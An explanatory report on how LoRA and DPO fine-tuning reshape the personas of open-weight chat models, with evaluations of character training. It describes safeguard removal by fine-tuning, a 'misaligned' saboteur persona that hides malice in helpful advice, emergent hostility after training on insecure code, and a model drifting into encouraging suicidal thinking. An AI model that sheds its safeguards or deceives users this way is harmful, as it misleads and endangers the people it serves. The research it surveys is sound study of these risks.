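# Changing the persona of open-weight AI models: cost, misuse and governance

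## What does it mean to release a model's weights, and where is its persona?

An open-weight model is an AI model with trained parameters, called weights, that anyone can download, run and alter. Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have released open-weight chat models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the leading closed ones. People who download a model can teach it a new language, give it a different character, or undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, usually by changing its weights.

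### What the weights are

A chat model is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines weights as the numerical parameters that determine a model's behaviour. Text goes in as numbers, each layer combines and transforms them, and the last layer yields a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. The code that runs the network is short by comparison, and everything the model has learned, such as facts about Paris or how to be polite, is in the weights.

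In practice, releasing a model's weights means putting a large file on a site such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists about 117 billion parameters for the larger of the company's two open-weight models, in a file of 61 gibibytes. The smaller model has 21 billion parameters in a file of 13 gibibytes, and runs on a machine with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory. Other releases are far bigger. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) gives 2.8 trillion parameters for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

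Developers set the weights in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing documents but not yet a good assistant.

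Post-training turns the base model into a chat model and needs much less computing power than training the base model. Developers show the network examples of good answers, then reward answers they like and penalize answers they don't. OpenAI used this stage to teach the gpt-oss models to reason step by step, use tools and refuse a wide range of requests, such as those for advice on illegal acts. OpenAI says the models ended up with a personality similar to ChatGPT's because it trained them with similar techniques. The refusals and the default personality both took shape during post-training, and both are patterns in the same file of numbers, so neither is a separate component that a developer could lock.

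### Where the persona sits

A model's persona is the character it shows by default: its manner, its apparent values and its attitude to the user. Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI?*, cautions that language models only appear to have personalities, and nothing here depends on their actually having them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds that a persona requires consistent values but not identical behaviour. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona. By that test, a model can joke about football and be serious about illness without changing its persona, but the persona probably has changed if the model starts to flatter users it used to correct.

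*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model's persona is one of many characters it learns to simulate in pre-training, which post-training then selects and refines. To predict novels, speeches and forum arguments well, a network has to model the people in them, so it becomes able to continue text in many different voices. Post-training uses dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", and adjusts the weights until the Assistant's lines are the ones the developer prefers. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, and they take seriously a rival view in which the network has some agency of its own, apart from the character's.

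Measurements from inside the models support the basic idea. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). The researchers had each model play 275 roles and put the same 240 questions to every role. They then averaged the network's internal activity (the numbers flowing between its layers) over the answers, which gave each role a point in a space. The main line along which the points differed ran from bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end to consultants, reviewers and evaluators at the other. The default persona lay almost at the extreme of the consultant end. This line was very similar across the three models, with correlations above 0.92.

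When the researchers then pushed the activity away from the Assistant end, the models more readily took on other identities, and a harder push often produced mystical, theatrical speech. This is better evidence than the map alone because it links the direction to behaviour. The persona is still only part of the models' internal activity. On ordinary chat answers, the role-derived directions explained between 19 and 34 per cent of the variation in that activity. The rest probably reflects the answer's subject and sentence structure.

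Much of this structure seems to predate post-training. Lu and colleagues passed the same role-played answers through the base version of Gemma and found nearly identical dimensions of variation. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took directions for particular traits from early in pre-training and found that they still steered the finished chat model. It concludes that post-training "only tunes its volume", meaning the persona's. This goes somewhat further than the evidence, which shows that these directions survived post-training, but post-training may also have added things that nobody looked for.

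Lu and colleagues write that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default persona. In one of their conversations, Llama 3.3 70B drifted from its usual character while talking with a simulated user in emotional distress, and it eventually encouraged suicidal thinking, even though nobody had changed its weights. The model can still produce other characters after post-training, so someone who wants one of them does not have to build it from scratch.

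### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning

The simplest way to shape a persona is with a system prompt, which is text that an operator places before the conversation. An operator might use it to tell the model to answer as a patient mathematics tutor. The prompt doesn't change the weights, and its effect ends when the operator removes it. Operators don't need access to the weights to do this, and businesses routinely do it through hosted services.

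Steering changes the network's internal activity while it runs. If h is the activity at some layer and v is the direction for a trait, the operator replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes such directions as patterns that control a model's character traits, and likens them loosely to parts of the brain. Steering also leaves the weights unchanged, but it requires access to the network's internal activity. An ordinary hosted service returns only text, so an outsider who wants to steer a model generally needs its weights.

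Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small, chosen set of examples. It changes what the network computes even without a prompt. LoRA and DPO, the two methods that have made persona change cheap, are both forms of fine-tuning. The examples don't have to be conversations with an assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that after models were fine-tuned only on third-person stories about human characters, the Assistant could show those characters' traits.

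Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) compared the three approaches in *Open Character Training*. They fine-tuned three small open-weight models to adopt 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic and loving ones, and found that these personas held up better against prompts designed to break them than personas created by system prompts or steering. Fine-tuning also produces a file that its maker can share, so others can use the new persona without doing any training.

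People can fine-tune some models without having the weights. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer supplies examples, and the company trains a version of the model on them and keeps it on its own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. Unlike a developer whose model is fine-tuned from released weights, the company can look at what the customer is doing.

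### A hosted model and a downloaded copy

When someone uses a model through a company's website or programming interface, every request passes through the company's computers. The company can screen requests and answers, limit how many requests a customer sends, and close accounts. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest relaying an *MIT Technology Review* article, reports that Anthropic automatically screens queries to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts. A company can also repair a fault for every user at once, or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in 2026 when a US Commerce Department export-control order forced it to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. Stanford HAI reasonably treats this as a warning about depending on closed models.

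None of this works on a downloaded copy, because the user runs it on their own machine and the developer sees neither the questions nor the answers. OpenAI acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune its gpt-oss models to get past their refusals, and that it would have no way to add protections or revoke access. It called the accompanying document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build the systems around the model and decide how to keep them safe.

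Only the protections in the weights themselves stay with a model after its developer releases it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release. But anyone who has the weights can remove it with further training.

Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional". A company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but no one can recall them afterwards. Hugging Face or GitHub can delete a model from its site, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. If the developer later discovers a flaw, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make people switch to it.

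Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but a developer can delay it through a staged release. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework with the Beijing-based group Concordia AI, first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then widened access through its own service, and finally published the full weights. It could have stopped at any point before publishing them.

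Hosting a model gives its developer only partial control over it. Tse and colleagues note that customers of hosted fine-tuning services can also override a closed model's guardrails. Thieves could also steal closed weights, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case as of December 2025. But a host can shut down a customer's altered model if it discovers one, which a developer cannot do once the model has been downloaded.

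### Open weights and open source

News reports often call these models "open source", but most of them are not. Meta published the weights of its first LLaMa model in February 2023, along with the code for running them. Young recounts that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a standard definition of open-source software, read the model's licence as prohibiting commercial reuse. The Initiative also requires an open-source model to come with its weights, the code that produced them and information about the training data. Stanford HAI goes further and calls for the data itself, or a thoroughly documented account of it that outsiders can audit.

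The distinction matters to scientists who want to know why a model behaves as it does, but much less for changing its persona. The Open Source Initiative acknowledges in its guidance on *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that practitioners do not necessarily use the original training data when they modify a trained model. They start from the weights and add their own examples. An open-weight release is therefore enough for everything described below.

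### What people change, and why the method is dual-use

Training for new skills is the most ordinary kind of modification. A hospital might train a model to take medical notes, or a university might train one to handle a minority language better. The aim is to improve the model at something it did badly, without changing its manner.

Changing a model's persona alters its manner and apparent values. Maiya and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, to adopt different personas. Asked where to buy steroids, the original model replies curtly that it can't help. The sarcastic version's reply includes a question about whether the user plans to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the poetic version's reply mentions rivers carving stone. All of the retrained versions still decline the request.

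Safeguard removal makes a model comply with requests it would previously have refused, though its tone may remain just as polite and helpful. WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that removing guardrails used to take time and deep expertise, but became far more accessible and popular in 2026.

These categories describe what a modifier intends, but the results can differ. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets accidentally weakened a model's safety training. Marks and colleagues discuss a case in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it began to express a desire to harm humans. Their explanation is that training on an answer also teaches the network what sort of character would give that answer.

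Persona training is a dual-use technology, meaning that people can use it for good or misuse it to cause harm. A method that makes a tutor kinder and more patient with a struggling pupil can also make a companion app that exploits a lonely user's affection. Maiya and colleagues used one method to produce both a "loving" persona, which became gentler and less arrogant, and a "misaligned" one, a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice, which became more argumentative and less remorseful. A company that hosts fine-tuning has at least some chance of noticing when a customer is making a harmful persona. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that once a model's weights are public, it can be difficult to tell legitimate uses from malicious ones.

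## How do LoRA and DPO change a model's behaviour?

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights while leaving the released weights unchanged. DPO, or direct preference optimization, is a training objective that uses pairs of answers to teach the model to favour the better one. Either method works without the other, but Maiya and colleagues used both to make their sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama.

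### Adding a small correction to a large matrix

Most of a network's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A layer receives a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix W and passes the result on. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, instead froze W and trained a correction beside it, so that the layer computes

(W + (α/r)BA)x

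W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Multiplying B by A gives a table of the same shape as W, so the two can be added. The person training the model picks the rank r, which is usually far smaller than d or k. The constant α (unrelated to the α in steering) scales the correction. With α = 32 and r = 64, for example, the layer adds half of BA. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as its developer released it.

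When the rank r is 1, A is a single row and B is a single column. Multiplying A by x gives one number, which measures how strongly the input contains a certain pattern, and the layer adds B multiplied by that number to its output. This resembles steering, but simple steering adds the same amount every time, while the adapter (B and A together) adds more or less depending on the input. A rank-64 adapter contains 64 such pairs of pattern and response.

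A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million weights. At rank 64, LoRA's matrices B and A together hold 524,288 numbers, about 3 per cent of that total. At rank 1, they would together hold 8,192.

Most of the possible changes to W are too complex for a correction this narrow to express. Hu and colleagues guessed that the useful changes are simple enough to fit, and tested this on GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. When the task was to turn questions into database queries, a rank-1 adapter reached 73.4 per cent accuracy and a rank-64 adapter 73.5 per cent. They did not expect a low rank to work for every task. If the new task were in a different language from the pre-training text, retraining the whole model could well do better.

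Hu and colleagues also compared the correction in one GPT-3 layer with W, the matrix it modified. The correction mostly amplified, by a factor of about 21, directions that W already contained but did not emphasize. This fits the evidence that post-training selects among characters a base model can already produce, though Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3 on tasks like query-writing and did not look at personas.

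### Why adapters save memory and travel easily

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. For every weight it adjusts, the computer must also store a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the next adjustment, and usually two running averages of past gradients. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) puts the total for a 65-billion-parameter model at more than 780 gigabytes. That is 12 bytes per weight, of which only 2 hold the weight itself. With LoRA, the other 10 bytes are needed only for the numbers in the adapter. The frozen weights must stay in memory because every training example passes through them, but Hu and colleagues still cut the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

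LoRA reduces computation less than it reduces memory use. It needs slightly more than two-thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning, according to *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that sells fine-tuning tools. For a matrix with N rows and N columns, full fine-tuning takes N² multiplications to run the layer, N² to pass the error signal back through it, and N² to work out the change to W. LoRA skips the last step but uses 6Nr multiplications for the adapter. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 64, the total is about 70 per cent of that for full fine-tuning.

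The finished adapter is a small file. Hu and colleagues' adapter for GPT-3 was 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model, because they used a rank of 4 and adapted only some of the matrices. Adapters that cover every layer are larger. Thinking Machines Lab counts 0.70 billion parameters in a rank-256 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, so a rank-64 adapter would have about 175 million. At two bytes per parameter, that adapter would be 350 megabytes, while the model is 16 gigabytes. Someone who already has the model can get the new persona by downloading only the adapter.

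Since W never changes, removing BA restores the original model. A school could keep one copy of a model on its server with two adapters, one for a patient mathematics tutor and one for a jokey quizmaster, and switch between them for each pupil. Thinking Machines Lab points out that common server software can also run several adapters in the same batch of requests.

A developer can also merge an adapter into the model by calculating W + (α/r)BA once and saving the result as ordinary weights. The merged model runs as fast as the original and needs no special software. Anyone who has the adapter can subtract it to recover W, but there is no simple way to separate the correction from the original weights using the merged file alone.

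Dettmers and colleagues further reduced the memory needed for training with quantized LoRA, or QLoRA. Quantizing means storing numbers less precisely. They stored the frozen weights at 4 bits each instead of 16, converted them back to 16 bits for each layer's calculations, and trained a 16-bit adapter on top. Training the 65-billion-parameter model then took less than 48 gigabytes, which fits on a single professional graphics card, and in their tests the results matched those of 16-bit training. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the adapter took up only 26 megabytes, compared with 5,048 for the 4-bit weights.

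### From human preferences to a single formula

LoRA works with any training goal, including imitating example answers. But good examples are expensive to write, and people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers. Researchers have trained models on such choices since at least 2017, and OpenAI used them to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on written examples. It then trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict which of several outputs people would prefer. Finally, it had the language model generate new answers, scored them with the reward model, and adjusted the language model's weights by reinforcement learning so that high-scoring answers became more likely. People preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to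 those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger.

This pipeline works, but it is complicated and often unstable. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that a single formula can replace the last two steps. They start from the standard assumption that a person prefers answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ with probability σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)), where R(x, y) is the reward, or quality score, of answer y to prompt x. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a much higher reward for y⁺ gives a probability close to 1.

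The reinforcement learning step looks for a model with high average reward that stays close to the starting model, which serves as the reference. Mathematicians already knew what the ideal solution looks like. If π₀(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives answer y, the ideal model's probability is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The constant β sets how strongly the training holds the model to the reference, and Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation also works backwards, giving the reward in terms of the probabilities:

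R(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. That leaves the DPO loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen answer, y⁻ the rejected one, π the model being trained and π₀ the frozen reference. Each term inside the square brackets is a log-ratio, which measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began. All logarithms are natural.

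Suppose a pupil asks why nobody can divide by zero. The chosen answer explains it patiently with an example about sharing sweets, and the rejected answer gives a correct but curt definition. The model starts training identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training raises the patient answer's log-ratio to +5 and lowers the curt one's to −5, the difference between them is 10. Multiplying by β = 0.1 gives 1, σ(1) is 0.731, and the loss falls to 0.313.

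| Log-ratio of chosen answer | Log-ratio of rejected answer | β × difference | σ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| +5 | −5 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| −2 | −12 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| −5 | +5 | −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 |

A log-ratio of +5 means that the whole answer has become about 148 times more likely. Because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, a 200-word answer reaches this ratio when each word becomes, on average, only about 2.5 per cent more likely.

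In the third row of the table, both answers have become less likely, yet the loss is as low as in the second row because only the difference counts. This happens in practice. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* guide, training typically widens the gap by making rejected answers less likely rather than making chosen ones more likely. So a model trained to avoid curt answers may not give the patient ones in the file. Users of the software can add an ordinary imitation loss on the chosen answers, which directly raises their probability.

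Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues also showed that a pair gets more weight the worse the model currently ranks its two answers. In the example, the weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 once the loss reaches 0.313, so a pair has less effect as the model learns to rank it correctly. When the researchers removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

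DPO needs no separate reward model, and the model does not have to generate new answers while it trains. It learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, much as in ordinary supervised learning. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than the usual reinforcement learning method, and did as well or better at summaries and single-turn dialogue. The tested models are close in size to those most hobbyists can train, but the results are weak evidence about the largest current models, which are much bigger.

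### One set of weights, two models

The DPO formula uses probabilities from two models, the one being trained and the reference. With full fine-tuning, the obvious way to get them is to keep complete copies of both in memory. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the second copy takes another 16 gigabytes.

LoRA makes that copy unnecessary. The reference is the model as it was before training, and LoRA leaves those weights unchanged. The software runs each pair of answers through the model once with the adapter on, to get π, and once with it off, to get π₀. Hugging Face's trainer does this automatically if the user supplies an adapter and no reference model.

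If someone has already used an adapter to teach a model to be a patient tutor and now wants to make it funnier with DPO, the reference should be the patient tutor, not the original model. Hugging Face suggests either merging the existing adapter into the weights first, or loading that adapter twice and training only one copy. People who use full fine-tuning can also avoid keeping a second model in memory by calculating all the reference probabilities before training, a step LoRA doesn't need.

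### Why pairs of answers suit manner and values

A rule for patience is hard to write, but it is easy to recognize the more patient of two replies. Pairs also let a trainer keep the content constant. In the division example, both answers are correct, so training doesn't favour either one for its correctness. If thousands of pairs about fractions, verbs and volcanoes all differ in the same way, the model will mostly learn that shared difference.

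*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) shows how strong this effect can be. The researchers signed each answer in a public dataset with a first name that people associate with a gender and an ethnic group, then simulated 60 annotators biased towards some of the names. Before training, the model was equally likely to sign with either kind of name. After DPO, it put a probability of 0.96 on the favoured kind, although the signature had nothing to do with the quality of the answer. The simulated bias was deliberately strong, but the researchers found a similar, unplanned effect with real annotators, whose preference for longer answers made the model more long-winded.

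This makes DPO well suited to persona training but easy to get wrong. If the cheerful answers in a dataset are also longer than the dull ones, the model will become wordy too. Even training on harmless task data can have side effects. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) found that DPO shifted measured personality traits once the amount of training was large enough.

The same approach works for values. *DiverValue-Bench* (2025), which tests whether a model can match the values of different populations, reports training LLaMA-2 and Qwen models with LoRA and DPO on preference pairs that came with a profile of the user. An answer that suited one profile could be wrong for another, so the model had to learn which answers suited which profiles.

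Models can write both answers in each pair. A stronger model can write the chosen answer while following a written description of the character, and the model to be trained can write the rejected one by answering as it normally would. No human has to compare the answers, because the trainer knows in advance which is chosen and which is rejected. Maiya and colleagues did this with descriptions of about ten sentences. The one for their humorous persona included gentle teasing and self-deprecating jokes.

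The drawback is that the two models differ in more than character. The stronger one may use different vocabulary, more headings or longer paragraphs, and Ferrara and colleagues' results suggest that DPO would teach those differences too. A trainer could reduce the problem by having the same model write both answers, one with the description and one without.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

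Early comparisons gave some reason to think that LoRA produces noticeably worse results than full fine-tuning, which would make it matter less for persona change. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on programming and mathematics, using up to 20 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of training text. Models trained with LoRA learned less of the new material but also kept more of their earlier abilities.

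Thinking Machines Lab tested when LoRA starts to do worse than full fine-tuning. Its researchers fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on instruction-following and reasoning data, using ranks from 1 to 512 and trying many learning rates for each. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights. LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. It did worse when the dataset held more information than the adapter could store, and in some cases when each training step used a large batch of examples.

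The adapter's placement also mattered. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices, which move information between words. Thinking Machines Lab got much better results by adapting the other large matrices in each layer as well, even when the total number of trained parameters stayed the same. Dettmers and colleagues had already found that they could match full fine-tuning only with adapters throughout the network.

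Persona training falls well within these limits. Thinking Machines Lab cites an estimate that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and puts the information in typical text at about 1 bit per token. At those rates, a rank-64 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B could hold about 350 million bits, while a set of 10,000 answers of 300 tokens each contains about 3 million. The estimate is rough, but it puts the adapter's capacity at more than 100 times the information in the training set.

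The Thinking Machines experiments did not include DPO or personas, so evidence on those comes from other studies. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a test on LLaMA-7B in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning at reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ferrara and colleagues applied DPO to a 0.5-billion-parameter model using full fine-tuning and to an 8-billion-parameter model using LoRA, and both models absorbed the annotators' biases. LoRA can evidently produce that kind of change, but the difference in model size rules out a direct comparison with full fine-tuning.

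The learning rate may account for some of the disagreement in the literature. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate that suits full fine-tuning, but has no good explanation for the ratio. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) found that fewer than 30 per cent of 64 earlier studies of LoRA variants had tuned the learning rate. When the team tuned it properly for plain LoRA and nine variants meant to improve on it, on four models with up to 13 billion parameters, the best results were all within 1 or 2 per cent of each other. Someone who wants to change a persona would probably gain more from testing a few learning rates than from using a newer variant.

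Full fine-tuning still outperforms LoRA on some tasks. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared the two methods on sorting prompts into safe and unsafe ones, using a network that reads text but does not write it. Ten of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst run of full fine-tuning. A learning rate four times too high lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for full fine-tuning. Sorting prompts is very different from adopting a persona, but the result is a reason not to treat the two methods as interchangeable.

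LoRA and full fine-tuning can change a model's weights differently even when the resulting models score equally. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA often adds strong new directions to a matrix that are unlike any in the original. This is hard to reconcile with Hu and colleagues' finding, from a single layer of one model, that the correction amplifies what is already there. The new directions also made the models forget more. LoRA models still forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones after one task, but they forgot more after several tasks in a row. That could matter for open-weight models in particular, because people often fine-tune a model that someone else has already fine-tuned.

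## How thoroughly can a released persona be replaced?

Fine-tuning can give a small open-weight model a new default persona that it keeps even when directly told to drop it. But the old persona can usually still be brought out, and the new one can fade when the model does something other than chat. Most of the public evidence comes from one study, *Open Character Training*, and from people who retested its models. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the study, wrote in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that character training (fine-tuning meant to shape a model's persona, not its skills) was still largely unexplored in public research in mid-2026.

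### Writing a character and training it in

Maiya and colleagues trained 11 versions each of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They described each persona in a short first-person "constitution" and refined the wording after testing early models.

They then used DPO to train the small model towards in-character answers from a larger one, GLM 4.5 Air, and away from its own usual answers. This step is known as distillation. If a user asks how to rescue a burnt stew, GLM playing a humorous character might tease them gently before suggesting a fix, while Llama would go straight to the fix. Some prompts came from a general dataset, and the researchers wrote others to bring out each trait, which greatly reduced the training data needed.

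In the last stage, introspection, the partly trained model wrote about itself. It answered ten prompts, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, 1,000 times each. It also held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, with both sides in character. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to imitate these 12,000 transcripts.

The introspection stage is meant to fill in details that the constitution leaves out. For example, the relaxed version of Llama expanded its name as "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI", and two copies of a sarcastic model generated a long conversation about watching paint dry. Introspection improved the results, but Maiya and colleagues did not vary the amount or source of the transcripts, so they can only speculate about why.

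### How well the new personas held

A model's answers to a personality questionnaire may have little to do with how it behaves, so Maiya and colleagues looked at its choices instead. They offered the model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing which. The model then answered an ordinary user's question, and GLM 4.5 Air guessed which trait the model had picked. The results of 25,000 such rounds gave each of about 150 traits an Elo score, a rating based on wins and losses, as in chess.

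Before training, the three models favoured different traits. Qwen tended to be methodical and formal, Llama was more colloquial, and Gemma was excitable and even anxious. After training on the loving constitution, the average rank correlation between their trait scores rose from 0.44 to 0.87, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The models also came to avoid traits opposed to the new persona, although the constitutions described only the behaviour the researchers wanted.

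Another test measured whether the models would abandon their personas when told to. The researchers added instructions such as one to ignore any role-play and answer as the model's "real identity". A separate program then tried to identify which of the 11 personas had produced each answer. Models given a persona through a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering preserved the persona much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. The fine-tuned models had the highest average scores.

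The researchers also applied subtler pressure by letting the original model answer a question, then asking the retrained model to "tell me more". The bland first answer encourages the retrained model to continue in the same voice. The first two rows of the table give the F1 score for how well the program recognized the persona in the second answer. F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and reaches 1 when there are none. Random guessing would score about 0.09. The other rows show how often GLM judged the fully trained model's answer more coherent than the alternative.

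| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 in follow-up, distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| F1 in follow-up, full method | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| More coherent than distillation only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

Steering lost partly because its strength is hard to set. When the researchers steered Llama towards sarcasm and asked about vaccines, it produced long strings of capitals and hyphenated words, while the fine-tuned version was sarcastic in normal sentences. But for Gemma, fine-tuning had no clear advantage over a system prompt, because 56.5 per cent is close to an even split and the margin of error is about 6 points.

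The models lost little ability when given the harmless personas. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the loving version of Llama scored 65.3 per cent and the original 67.4. Qwen's score barely changed. But some individual results changed more than Maiya and colleagues' summary suggests. The loving Qwen lost 7 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and gained more than 10 on WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning.

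The misaligned persona lowered scores more. On MMLU, Llama fell from 67.4 to 53.9 per cent and Gemma from 60.6 to 56.8, while Qwen barely changed, from 74.1 to 73.5. On TruthfulQA, all three fell by between 8 and 19 points, and Qwen fell furthest. Maiya and colleagues think the scores may have fallen because the persona is meant to mislead people. Qwen's results fit that explanation well, because a model that had lost knowledge should have done worse on MMLU too.

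These tests have some weaknesses, most of which Maiya and colleagues acknowledge. All three models have fewer than 10 billion parameters. GLM 4.5 Air wrote the model answers for training and then judged both the traits and the coherence, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. No human raters checked the results. The program that identified personas had to choose one of the 11, with no option for "ordinary assistant". A high F1 score therefore means the persona was recognizable, but one joke in an otherwise standard answer might be enough to make it so.

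### What other researchers found in the same models

*EigenBench* (2025) reduces the dependence on a single judge by having a group of models compare one another's answers against a written constitution. It gives more weight to the judges that the group trusts more. Its results supported the claim that Maiya and colleagues' training had made Llama more loving.

*Side Effects of Character Training* applied the same method to 11 of the Qwen personas, with moral dilemmas as prompts, and added Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to the group. On average, training raised a model's score on its own constitution by 156 points, which on this scale means a score about 2.5 times as high. The sycophantic persona gained the most, 241 points. A persona based on general goodness gained only 15, probably because Qwen's developer had already trained the model to be helpful and honest.

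Training Qwen on any of the other ten constitutions, including the loving one, lowered its goodness score. The sarcastic model gained 140 points on the misaligned constitution, more than the 115 gained by the misaligned model. Some of this may come from how the judges interpreted the answers, since a sarcastic answer to a moral dilemma can easily look malicious. But when the researchers produced sarcasm with a system prompt, the judges treated it as an obvious performance, and the link between sarcasm and higher misalignment scores disappeared.

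System prompts were also less consistent. They worked well for humour, sarcasm, poetry and nonchalance, which are mostly matters of style. For the mathematical persona, the prompt lowered the score by 26 points while training raised it by 223. So a jokey assistant may not need training, but some other characters seem hard to produce without changing the weights.

The most serious challenge to the original results comes from *Character trained models can struggle to generalise*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It reproduced the F1 scores in chat, getting 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma. It then gave the same models office-style tasks with simulated tools, which ended with the model sending an email. When the program had only the email to identify the persona from, the scores fell to between 0.29 and 0.55.

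These scores are still well above chance, and the full method beat distillation alone. One reader suggested that the models might tone down their character in emails, as people do. The experiment couldn't check this because it didn't include emails written in an ordinary chat. Whatever the reason, the training used only chat, and much of the persona did not carry over to emails. Someone who retrains a model to be a warm companion can't assume it will be equally warm when it books appointments.

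### Larger models

A replication on a personal blog, *Open Character Training: Does model size matter?*, trained a sycophantic persona into Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The smaller model began to agree with users who said the Earth was flat, while the larger one praised their curiosity but still told them that it is round. The rank correlation between each model's trait preferences before and after training was 0.42 for the small model and 0.70 for the large one, so the large model kept more of its original character. This is only weak evidence that larger models resist persona changes more, because the replication tested one persona, made 2,000 comparisons per model instead of 25,000, and used a small Llama as the judge.

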